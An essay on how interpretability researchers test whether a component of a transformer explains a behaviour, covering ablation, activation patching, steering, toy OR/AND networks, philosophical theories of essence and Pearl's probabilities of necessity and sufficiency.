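# When an internal component explains a model's behaviour: necessity, sufficiency and deducibility

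## Behaviours, components and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce the networks' behaviour. People design the training procedure but do not choose what a network learns from it, so there is no specification that explains why a language model answers as it does, and researchers have to find out by experiment. Much of the work that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that some part of a network explains something the network does.

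Researchers usually run two tests of whether a component explains a model's behaviour, as Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They remove the component and check that the behaviour fails (necessity), and they keep the component while disabling the rest of the model and check that the behaviour survives (sufficiency). A full explanation must also allow someone who knows what the component does and how it connects to the rest of the model to derive the behaviour without running the model (deducibility).

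### One run of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a transformer takes in text and scores every possible next word. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so that after twelve layers the stream is a plain sum:

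final stream = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

The embedding is the starting vector, and each other term is what one block wrote. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and every earlier one to compute a weight for each. It then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes a transformed version of the sum into the stream. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy forward a name that appeared earlier.

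The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in each layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the length of the stream. The numbers in the long middle list are the MLP's *neurons*. The *activation* of a neuron, a head or any other part is the value it takes on a given input.

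After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### A behaviour and its score

In claims that a component explains a behaviour, the behaviour is a regular pattern in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs, measured by a stated score. A common example is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model should answer "Mary" after reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues built their inputs from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and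 traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Li and Subramani ran the task in 2026 on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

The usual score is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the value was positive 99.3% of the time. At a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since many sentences can also continue with a word that is neither name.

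Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several reasons to measure the difference between two names' logits rather than a probability. Some parts of the model raise the logits of all names equally because the sentence needs a name at that point, and taking the difference cancels this effect. Contributions to the residual stream also add up approximately in logits, but not in probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

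### Components, features and circuits

A *component* is any internal part of a model that a claim singles out, from a whole layer to a single neuron. Smaller parts are often easier to describe, but there are more of them to test. The five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, few enough to test one by one, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

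Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so no single label fits it. Researchers can look for *directions* instead. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, say 0.8 times one neuron minus 0.3 times another and so on, and it may track a single property where no single neuron does. A *feature* is a direction, or some other learned unit in the activations, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers can't test them all and need a method to propose candidates.

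The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a code several times longer, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed direction for each active entry, in proportion to the entry's size. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total size of the code's entries, and this penalty keeps the code sparse. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it most. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role in the model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers with random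 weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so it is not settled that neurons are the worse unit.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. All parts write to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. This makes the graph of possible connections dense, and a circuit includes only a few of them.

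The induction circuit is a small example. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model should continue the repetition with C. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and copies its token, C, to the output. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, and that larger models do it in more complicated ways.

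### Ablation

Researchers use *ablation* to learn what a component contributes. They replace its activation during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how far the score falls. The result depends heavily on what replaces the activation, and there are three common choices.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and they found the results noisy. Later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and will malfunction without it, whether or not the component does anything for the task.

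*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. In the Mary and John sentences, a name always occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model may be using. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), and did so separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

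*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with its activation on one other input. Its advantage is that the model does produce this value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that replacing activations with zeros or averages can push a model too far from any state it could reach.

### Activation patching, in both directions

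Resample ablation is one half of a more general technique, *activation patching*, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. It uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but has a different correct answer. For the running task, the clean prompt can be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John".

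To patch *corrupted into clean*, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, a researcher:

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the component's activation;
2. runs the model on the clean prompt, but overwrites that component's activation with the saved one and lets all later layers recompute;
3. compares the logit difference with that of an ordinary clean run.

If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the component was necessary to maintain the behaviour. This direction bears on necessity.

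In denoising, or patching *clean into corrupted*, the researcher saves the component's activation from the clean run, inserts it into the corrupted run, and checks whether the preference for "Mary" returns. If it does, the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour, but only in a limited sense, because the saved activation of a component late in the network also reflects the computation of every earlier part that fed into it during the clean run.

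Researchers often report the result as a share:

share recovered = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the clean prompt scores +3.5 and the corrupted prompt −3.5. A patch that raises the corrupted run's score to +2.1 has recovered 5.6 out of 7, or 80%. But a patch that just breaks the model will also score about 50% on this formula, because it pulls the logits of the two names towards each other and their difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

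Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A component that registers "a name comes next" does the same thing in both sentences above, so patching will not detect it, however much the behaviour depends on it. Changing the corrupted prompt changes which components patching detects. For instance, if a third name replaces the second "John", patching will detect the components that register that a name has occurred twice.

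### Steering

*Steering* pushes an activation along a chosen direction, where ablation and patching replace it:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Researchers commonly find a direction for a property by averaging the activations on prompts that show the property and subtracting the average on prompts that lack it. They have used this method to find directions in the residual stream that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. If adding the direction produces the behaviour on inputs that would not otherwise show it, this is some evidence of sufficiency. Removing the direction is an ablation, which provides evidence about necessity.

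Steering is weaker evidence than patching. The researcher chooses the strength freely, so the resulting activations can fall outside the range that the model produces on real text. Barez and colleagues add that steering may change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but do not call it an explanation.

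### The OR network and the AND network

Even in a network with two internal nodes, a node can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one such network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one node is 1. A companion network has the same two nodes but outputs A AND B, which is 1 only if both are 1. Without intervention, the output of both networks equals the input, and this is the behaviour to explain. The table gives the output for every way of fixing one or both nodes.

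| Intervention | OR, X = 0 | OR, X = 1 | AND, X = 0 | AND, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| A set to 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B set to 1 | **1** | 1 | **1** | 1 |

Bold marks the cases where the output no longer equals the input.

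Under zero ablation, setting A to 0 in the OR network does not change the output, so A is not necessary. B is sufficient, because the output is still correct when only B remains. By symmetry, A is also sufficient and B is not necessary. Only setting both nodes to 0 breaks the behaviour, so the pair is necessary although neither node is. In the AND network, setting either node to 0 breaks the behaviour on input 1, so each node is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because the remaining node cannot produce a 1 by itself.

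Patching gives the same results. Let X = 1 be the clean input and X = 0 the corrupted one. Patching corrupted into clean means setting a node to 0 while X = 1. Doing this to either node changes the output of the AND network but not that of the OR network. Patching clean into corrupted means setting a node to 1 while X = 0, which changes the output of the OR network but not that of the AND network. A researcher who patches single nodes in only one direction will therefore miss both nodes in one of the two networks. Heimersheim and Nanda find both patterns in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires strong evidence for a circuit to show that patching restores the behaviour and ablation destroys it, with the same effect on examples held out from the search.

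The verdicts also depend on the replacement value. Suppose a researcher ablates nodes by setting them to 1 instead of 0. In the OR network, fixing A at 1 breaks the behaviour on input 0, so A looks necessary. In the AND network, fixing A at 1 leaves the behaviour intact, so A looks dispensable and B sufficient. These verdicts are the reverse of those from ablating to 0. An activation in a real transformer has no value that naturally means "off", as 0 does in a toy network, so a claim that a component is necessary or sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the ablated activations.

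## What the essence of a behaviour would be

Researchers who say that a component explains a behaviour may mean only that ablating the component lowers the model's score. The strongest version of the claim is that the component's activity is what the behaviour is, just as a lunar eclipse is the earth blocking the sun's light from the moon. In philosophy, a thing's *essence* is what makes it the kind of thing it is, and its other typical properties follow from that essence. A researcher who announces *the* mechanism of a behaviour is claiming to have found something close to its essence.

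### Eclipses and thunder

Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific knowledge from the fourth century BC, held that to know what a thing is and to know why it is are the same. What is an eclipse of the moon? The moon's loss of light when the earth screens it. Why does the moon lose its light? Because the earth screens it. He set out such answers as a *demonstration*, a deduction that gives the reason for its conclusion:

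1. Whatever the earth screens from the sun loses its light.
2. The earth is screening the moon from the sun.
3. So the moon loses its light.

The screening is the *middle term*, which links the moon to the loss of light and appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. For Aristotle, every search for an explanation is a search for a middle term. He thought that a good deduction shows the essence, though no deduction can prove it.

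Aristotle's other example was thunder. Fire goes out in a cloud, the quenching makes a noise, and so there is a noise in the cloud. This deduction is valid even though thunder actually comes from air that lightning suddenly heats. Deriving a phenomenon from a proposed essence therefore does not show that the essence is real. Researchers have to check the premises separately, and in a neural network they do this with ablation and patching.

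Even a valid deduction from true premises can fail to explain its conclusion. Planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. Aristotle accepted this as a proof of the fact but not of the reason, because the planets' nearness is why they do not twinkle. Similarly, if a full moon casts no shadows and nothing visible stands in the way, there must be an eclipse, but this doesn't explain what an eclipse is. Interpretability researchers can also mistake such a deduction for an explanation. An activation late in a network may just record an answer that earlier layers have determined, in which case it will predict the output very well but won't explain why the model produced it. Aristotle required an explanatory deduction to run from cause to effect, and the twentieth-century deductive model of explanation was weaker for leaving out this rule.

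The earth's screening meets three demands. When it happens, the moon goes dark (sufficiency). Without it there is no eclipse, even if the moon went dark some other way, such as by burning out (necessity). Someone who understands the geometry can also work out facts that are not in the definition, such as that the moon is eclipsed only when it is full (deducibility).

### Triangles and gold

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), distinguished two meanings of "essence". The *nominal essence* of a kind is the description people use to decide which things to call by its name. The *real essence* is the inner constitution on which the thing's other properties depend.

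A triangle is a space enclosed by three straight lines. People recognise triangles by this feature, and the same feature explains the other properties all triangles share. For example, we can prove that the angles add up to 180 degrees, without measuring them, by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The three angles that now meet at that corner equal the triangle's three angles, and together they make a straight line.

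Gold's nominal essence differs from its real essence. In Locke's day, its nominal essence was a yellow, heavy, malleable body that melts in fire without evaporating. Its real essence was the arrangement of its parts, which are too small to see. Locke thought this arrangement was generally unknown, so he could not deduce gold's properties from it as a geometer deduces a triangle's. Chemists have since identified gold as the element with 79 protons in its nucleus.

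Interpretability researchers define a behaviour by a set of inputs and a score, which together give its nominal essence. With fifteen sentence templates and a logit difference, they can tell whether GPT-2 small is identifying indirect objects, but not how it does so. The circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found is a candidate for the real essence. By Locke's standard, the behaviour's other properties must depend on its real essence too. One of these properties is that the model prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of cases. A circuit that accounted for the average score but not for these errors would explain only the property that researchers had used to find it.

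### Socrates and his set

Many twentieth-century philosophers reduced essence to necessity, holding that a property is essential to a thing if and only if the thing could not exist without it. Fine accepted only half of this in *Essence and Modality* (1992, in print 1994). He agreed that a thing cannot lack its essential properties, but argued that it may also have inessential properties that it cannot lack. His main example is Socrates and {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates.

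1. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, then {Socrates} exists.
2. Necessarily, if both exist, Socrates is a member of {Socrates}.
3. So, necessarily, if Socrates exists, he is a member of {Socrates}.
4. If every property that a thing cannot lack is essential to it, then it is essential to Socrates to be a member of {Socrates}.

The conclusion in step 4 looks false. Nobody needs to know about sets to understand what a person is. But containing Socrates is part of what the set is. The membership is necessary for both Socrates and the set but essential only to the set, so a property can be necessary without being essential. Similarly, Socrates could not have been the Eiffel Tower, and could not have existed without there being infinitely many prime numbers, but neither fact is part of what he is. *Essence and Modality: Continued Debate* (2024) gives Fine's explanation that an essential property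 has to help answer the question "What is it?", which many necessary properties don't.

Fine thinks the account can't be repaired by requiring that the property be relevant to the thing, because only someone who already knows the essences could say why Socrates is relevant to the set but the set is not relevant to Socrates. He also imagines two philosophers who agree on every fact about what is necessary for persons, minds and bodies, but still disagree about their essences. One takes minds and bodies to be abstractions from persons, and the other takes persons and minds to be abstractions from bodies.

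An ablation shows only that this model, with these weights and this replacement value, loses the behaviour. That is a much weaker necessity than the kind Fine discusses, which holds in every possible situation. If even Fine's kind does not make a property essential, a drop in the score cannot show that a component is the essence of the behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small needs its token embeddings to answer "Mary", as it does for every other task.

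A property can be both necessary and sufficient for being a particular thing without being its essence. Being the only member of {Socrates} is necessary and sufficient for being Socrates, but it is not his essence. In *Essence and Knowledge*, Sgaravatti (2024) argues that this is because the property teaches us so little about Socrates, whereas containing Socrates is nearly all there is to know about the set. He therefore defines an essential property as a necessary one that is also a significant source of knowledge about the thing. This makes essence depend partly on human cognitive capacities, which people who believe in mind-independent essences will object to. But it gives a reason to require deducibility, since a component may pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency while a researcher who knows this is still unable to derive anything further about the behaviour from it.

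Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Fine's two philosophers. They can overwrite a late attention head, leave an earlier one alone, and learn which depends on which, whereas nobody can remove the set and keep Socrates. Researchers reach the same stalemate only when two explanations predict the same result for every intervention.

### One property behind many

Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020) argue in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* that a property is essential to a scientific kind because it is *super-explanatory*, meaning that it is a single property that explains the many properties members of the kind share. Pieces of gold, for example, have the same density, melting point, colour and conductivity. Their atomic number causes all of these similarities, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

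The super-explanatory property can lie outside the thing itself. Godman and Papineau hold that species have historical essences, so tigers are alike because they descend from common ancestors. If something similar is true of language models, the super-explanatory fact about a behaviour could be in the training data. Models from several developers can all identify indirect objects, and the most obvious thing they share is that they learned from human writing. A component could then produce the behaviour in one model without explaining why different models share it.

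Some kinds have no super-explanatory property, because their characteristic features cause one another. Insomnia, fatigue and worry can sustain one another in a depressed person without a common cause. A chatbot's tone might persist in a similar way, since each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Where one component seems to raise or lower many traits together, as researchers have reported for a "persona" feature, it is at least the right sort of candidate for a super-explanatory property.

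Published criticism has focused on the last step of the argument, from "explains the shared properties" to "essential". Atomic number explains gold's density given the actual laws of nature, but it is unclear why it would follow that nothing with a different atomic number could be gold under different laws. A defender might reply that the laws of nature are necessary, but then the necessity comes from the laws and is not established by atomic number being super-explanatory. A similar gap arises for components when a model is trained further. A feature may explain twenty traits of the current model, but this does not show that the traits would disappear if further training removed the feature.

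Kovacs's *Essence, Grounding, and Explanation* surveys a more relaxed proposal by Meghan Sullivan, on which a property is essential only relative to a type of explanation. On this view, a coin is essentially a conductor in physics, because any physical explanation involving it has to mention that it conducts electricity, but it is essentially money in economics, where any explanation involving it has to mention that it is a unit of account.

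Critics reply that this counts too many properties as essential. Every explanation of Jasmine's perfect grades may have to mention that she studies hard, but she could stop studying and still be Jasmine. This is a good objection to a theory of what Jasmine is, but it matters less for a behaviour, where the answer does depend on the question chosen. The heads that detect the repeated name are indispensable for explaining why the model outputs "Mary" and not "John", but they may be irrelevant to why it outputs a name at all.

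### Where the questions stop

One explanation of why water contains hydrogen is that containing hydrogen is part of what water is, and it is hard to know what to ask next. The philosopher Martin Glazier, whom Kovacs cites on this point, calls such explanations *ultimate*. Most causal explanations are not ultimate; if a window broke because Suzy threw a rock, we can still ask why she threw it. On Glazier's account, facts about a thing's nature have no further explanation of the same kind. For example, it is not part of water's nature to have the nature it has.

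An explanation can also combine the two kinds. Saltpetre dissolves in water because it is a nitrate salt and such salts dissolve, which is a causal explanation. It is a nitrate salt because that is what saltpetre is, which needs no further explanation.

Explaining a behaviour by a component is like explaining an event by Suzy's rock, because one can always ask a further why-question. One can ask why the head attends to a particular word, why it has the weights it does, and what in the training data produced them. Calling the component the essence of the behaviour can make these questions seem closed when nobody has answered them. Michael Gorman's definition of essence, also in Kovacs's survey, shows how far back they might lead. On this definition, a feature is essential to a thing only if none of the thing's other features even partly explains it. A late head that copies a name is therefore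 a poor candidate for the essence of a behaviour, because what it does on any input depends on what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream.

### Whether there are essences at all

The philosopher W. V. Quine called essentialism a "metaphysical jungle". O'Dwyer (2025), in *Explanatory Challenges and Neo-Aristotelian Essentialism*, summarises his objection: there is no principled way to sort a thing's properties into essential and inessential ones, and essences belong to our descriptions of things. Quine's example was a mathematician who cycles. If we think of this person as a mathematician, being rational seems essential and having two legs incidental, but the reverse seems true if we think of them as a cyclist. Similarly, an attention head that moves names on one set of texts may move other words on another, and which of these seems to be its nature may depend on the texts the researcher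 looked at first.

O'Dwyer adds the problem of explaining what connects our beliefs about essences to the essences themselves. Suppose Elliott, who lives in Boston, has detailed beliefs about daily life in a remote village in Nepal, and they are all true. We would call this luck unless something connected him to the village, such as a live video feed. A researcher who changes a component's activation and sees the output change has such a connection for a causal claim about the component, but not for the further claim that this cause is what the behaviour *is*.

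Mizrahi, in *Essentialism*, argues that people find essences natural because assuming them is a mental shortcut. People feel sure that a cat could not have been a banana. This may be because they detect the cat's essence, or because the human mind sorts the world quickly by assuming that each category has a hidden nature. Mizrahi prefers the second explanation because it is simpler, fits what psychologists know about other shortcuts such as stereotypes, and makes testable predictions, for instance that young children will use the shortcut too, which they do. The argument implies only that intuitions are not a strong reason to believe in essences. It leaves open whether scientific evidence, such as an element's atomic number, is a better reason.

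Most psychologists who accept the shortcut have assumed, much as Locke did, that people imagine a hidden cause. Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, tested this in three experiments with 608 online participants. In the first, people looked at a picture of, say, a bee and typed the features they thought were most important to making it a bee. They then typed what explains why it has those features. Two researchers coded each answer by whether it appealed to a purpose ("to open a can for us") or to an underlying cause such as DNA. The second experiment asked why siblings differ (why do some heron chicks have larger beaks than others in the litter?) or why species differ (why do herons have larger beaks than robins?). The third repeated the first with randomly selected animals and non-living kinds.

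| What participants explained | Purpose only | Cause only |
|---|---|---|
| Features of artifacts | 79% | 0% |
| Features of animals | 79% | 1% |
| Differences between siblings | 3% | 62% |
| Differences between species | 79% | 1% |
| Features of randomly selected animals | 67% | 2% |
| Features of randomly selected non-living kinds | 5% | 25% |

Ignorance of genetics cannot explain this, since participants readily cited genetics when asked about siblings. Rose and Nichols conclude that people treat a species' purpose as part of its essence. Participants may instead have heard "why does it have those features?" as "what are they for?", at least when the question was about an animal. Lead has no obvious purpose, and 48% of the answers about it gave only a cause, the highest share among the non-living kinds.

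Either way, the result is a reason to be careful with labels, because researchers often name a component after what it seems to be for, as with a "refusal direction". If readers accept purposes as explanations this easily, they will feel that the name explains how the model refuses, even when no one has explained it yet.

Scientists are prone to a related error. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation*, ran nine experiments, seven with 1,673 lay adults and children and two with 275 scientists from top departments. When explaining unfamiliar phenomena, even the scientists gave more weight to a thing's inherent properties, and less to its surroundings, than established science does. A language model's surroundings include the prompt and the training data, and an explanation that cites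 one internal component is the kind people adopt too early.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. Their *Explanatory View Hypothesis* is that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand.

The argument is that a network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities make short descriptions possible. For example, a table of a pendulum's position at every moment would be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. So a network that generalises has internal structure that someone could describe more briefly than by listing its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of the behaviour in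 terms of that structure the *ur-explanation*, and they argue that there is only one. It is about as close as the field comes to Locke's real essence. An important difference is that Locke could not see the parts of gold, while interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation exactly but do not understand them.

This gives them a standard stricter than matching outputs. Suppose an explanation predicts an activation *s* at each layer *i*, and the model's real activation there is *x*. The explanation is *explanatorily faithful* over a set of inputs to the extent that

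sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for the inputs in the set.

Two programs can sort the same lists correctly by different methods. Each reproduces the other's outputs, but neither is explanatorily faithful to the other, because their intermediate steps differ.

On its own, the definition is too easy to satisfy. A complete copy of the weights predicts every activation perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation must compress in a way that helps people understand, which a zip file does not. Much then depends on what they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They say mechanistic interpretability needs this conjecture to hold in order to succeed. They also concede that some networks have memorised answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics,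 so not every ur-explanation will be interesting. Even a network with a tidy ur-explanation may not divide into components that match the behaviours on a researcher's list.

### Is a behaviour like gold?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* separates the question of whether nature or people fixed a kind's boundaries from the question of whether the kind has an essence. Gold is a good candidate for having both natural boundaries and an essence. It existed before there were chemists, and its samples turned out to share many properties that nobody had used to identify them.

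Researchers set the boundaries of a behaviour when they choose the inputs and the score. This gives no reason to expect the behaviour to have an essence, though it doesn't rule one out, since triangles have an essence and people set their boundaries too. A behaviour may be more like jade. For centuries people used one word for a hard green ornamental stone, and chemists then found that it covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jade therefore has no single inner constitution to discover, although there is nothing wrong with the word.

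A behaviour could turn out like this across models, or within one model if different heads produce the right answer on different sentences. For example, a pair of heads continues a repeated sequence in a two-layer network, but such a pair doesn't fully explain the behaviour in larger networks, so "induction" in general can't be defined as that pair.

Researchers can investigate whether a given behaviour is more like gold or more like jade. They can define it on one set of inputs, find the component, and then examine properties the definition didn't use: which mistakes the model makes, how it handles other phrasings, and what else changes when they change the component. If one component accounts for most of these properties, with no more detail than the behaviour requires (Stephen Yablo's requirement that causes be *proportional* to their effects), then the behaviour is enough of a kind, in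 that model, for talk of its essence to be useful. If the mistakes fall into two groups that depend on different heads, the researchers have found two behaviours under one name, and each needs its own explanation.

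## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a researcher says that a late attention head in GPT-2 small "moves the name" to the end of the sentence. No experiment could refute this claim as stated. If ablating the head lowered the score by 3%, the researcher could say that the head moves the name a little, and if the score did not fall at all, that another head may have taken over. To make the claim testable, the researcher must specify six things before running the experiment: the behaviour and its contrast, the inputs, the score, the component, the intervention and the threshold.

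The contrast matters because "Why does the model answer 'Mary'?" can mean "Why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" or "Why a name and not some other word?" Philosophers call the two sides of the contrast the fact and the foil. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues argue in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2022) that every explanation compares the two, even if nobody mentions the foil. For example, a loan applicant cares less about why their credit score is exactly what it is than about why it is below 700. The score for the model's output must also fit the contrast. The logit difference between the two names suits the question about "John", but the question about names and other words needs a different score, such as the total probability of all names.

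*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components rank as most important. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

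With all six choices made, the claim about the head might read:

> On sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name is 3.56. Replacing this head's output at the last word with its average over three-name sentences from the same template lowers that mean to below 1.78.

A result of 2.5 would refute the claim. The threshold, half the original score, is arbitrary, but the researcher can't move it after seeing the result. The claim doesn't cover other phrasings or other models, which need their own tests.

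### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next rung up. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl illustrates the gap between the first two rungs with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but they would learn nothing about the weather by turning it on themselves.

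*Association.* Suppose the researcher records the head's activation on thousands of sentences and finds that it predicts whether the model will prefer the right name. This shows that the head carries information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information.

The researcher now intervenes by ablating the head on the same sentences, and the mean logit difference falls from 3.56 to, say, 1.2. This shows that the ablation lowers the mean logit difference on these sentences, but not that the head is *the* mechanism or that the same would happen with differently worded sentences.

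For a counterfactual claim, the researcher picks one sentence on which the model preferred the wrong name and asks whether it would have preferred the right one if the head's activation had been different. A positive answer applies only to that sentence.

Average effects can't answer questions about single cases. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) gives the example of a player who bets on a coin toss. The player wins half the time whatever they guess, so guessing heads instead of tails has no average effect. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. Similarly, an attention head that raised the logit difference by 2 on half the sentences and lowered it by 2 on the rest would have a mean effect of zero.

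*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference, and that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. This second point seems too pessimistic for the simplest counterfactuals. Pearl computes a counterfactual by inferring the background conditions from what happened, changing one variable, and recomputing the outcome under the same conditions. The first step is hard for fires and patients, because nobody can observe everything that contributed to the outcome. A transformer's background conditions are its weights and the prompt, and the researcher has both, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed gives the exact answer. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder. Many different changes to the activations might count as the model not noticing that "John" occurs twice,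 and they may give different answers.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defines necessity and sufficiency as probabilities of counterfactuals. Let C be a possible cause and E its effect, each equal to 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. E(C=0) is the value E would take if someone set C to 0.

PN = P( E(C=0) = 0 | C = 1, E = 1 )

PS = P( E(C=1) = 1 | C = 0, E = 0 )

Among cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, the *probability of necessity* (PN) is the share in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Courts use this standard when they ask whether a plaintiff would have escaped harm but for the defendant's action. Among cases where neither occurred, the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the share in which the cause would have produced the effect. The two can differ widely. A shot from 1,000 metres away rarely hits anyone, so its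 PS is low. But if such a shot did kill someone, that person would probably not have died without it, so its PN is high.

Patching a component's corrupted activation into the clean run gives evidence about its probability of necessity (PN), and patching its clean activation into the corrupted run gives evidence about its probability of sufficiency (PS). Both are easy to calculate for the OR and AND networks, in which nodes A and B copy the input. We treat A as the cause and the network's output as the effect.

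- In the OR network, if A and the output are both 1, then B is 1 too. Setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, so PN = 0. If A and the output are both 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, so PS = 1.
- In the AND network, if A and the output are both 1, setting A to 0 changes the output to 0, so PN = 1. If A and the output are both 0, then B is 0 too. Setting A to 1 leaves the output at 0, so PS = 0.

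These values depend on A and B always agreeing. Suppose instead that two independent coin tosses set A and B. In the OR network, changing A from 1 to 0 then turns the output off only when B is 0, which is true in half the cases where A is 1. In the AND network, changing A from 0 to 1 turns the output on only when B is 1, which is true in half the cases where A is 0.

| | OR: PN | OR: PS | AND: PN | AND: PS |
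|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy the input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B are independent | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

(Pearl's 2019 article works through the AND case with a match and oxygen, which together make a fire, and gets 1/3 for independent coins. That calculation conditions only on there being no fire. The formula also conditions on the match being unlit, which gives 1/2.)

The networks are the same in both rows and only the distribution of cases has changed, so a claim of necessity or sufficiency has to specify the inputs it covers.

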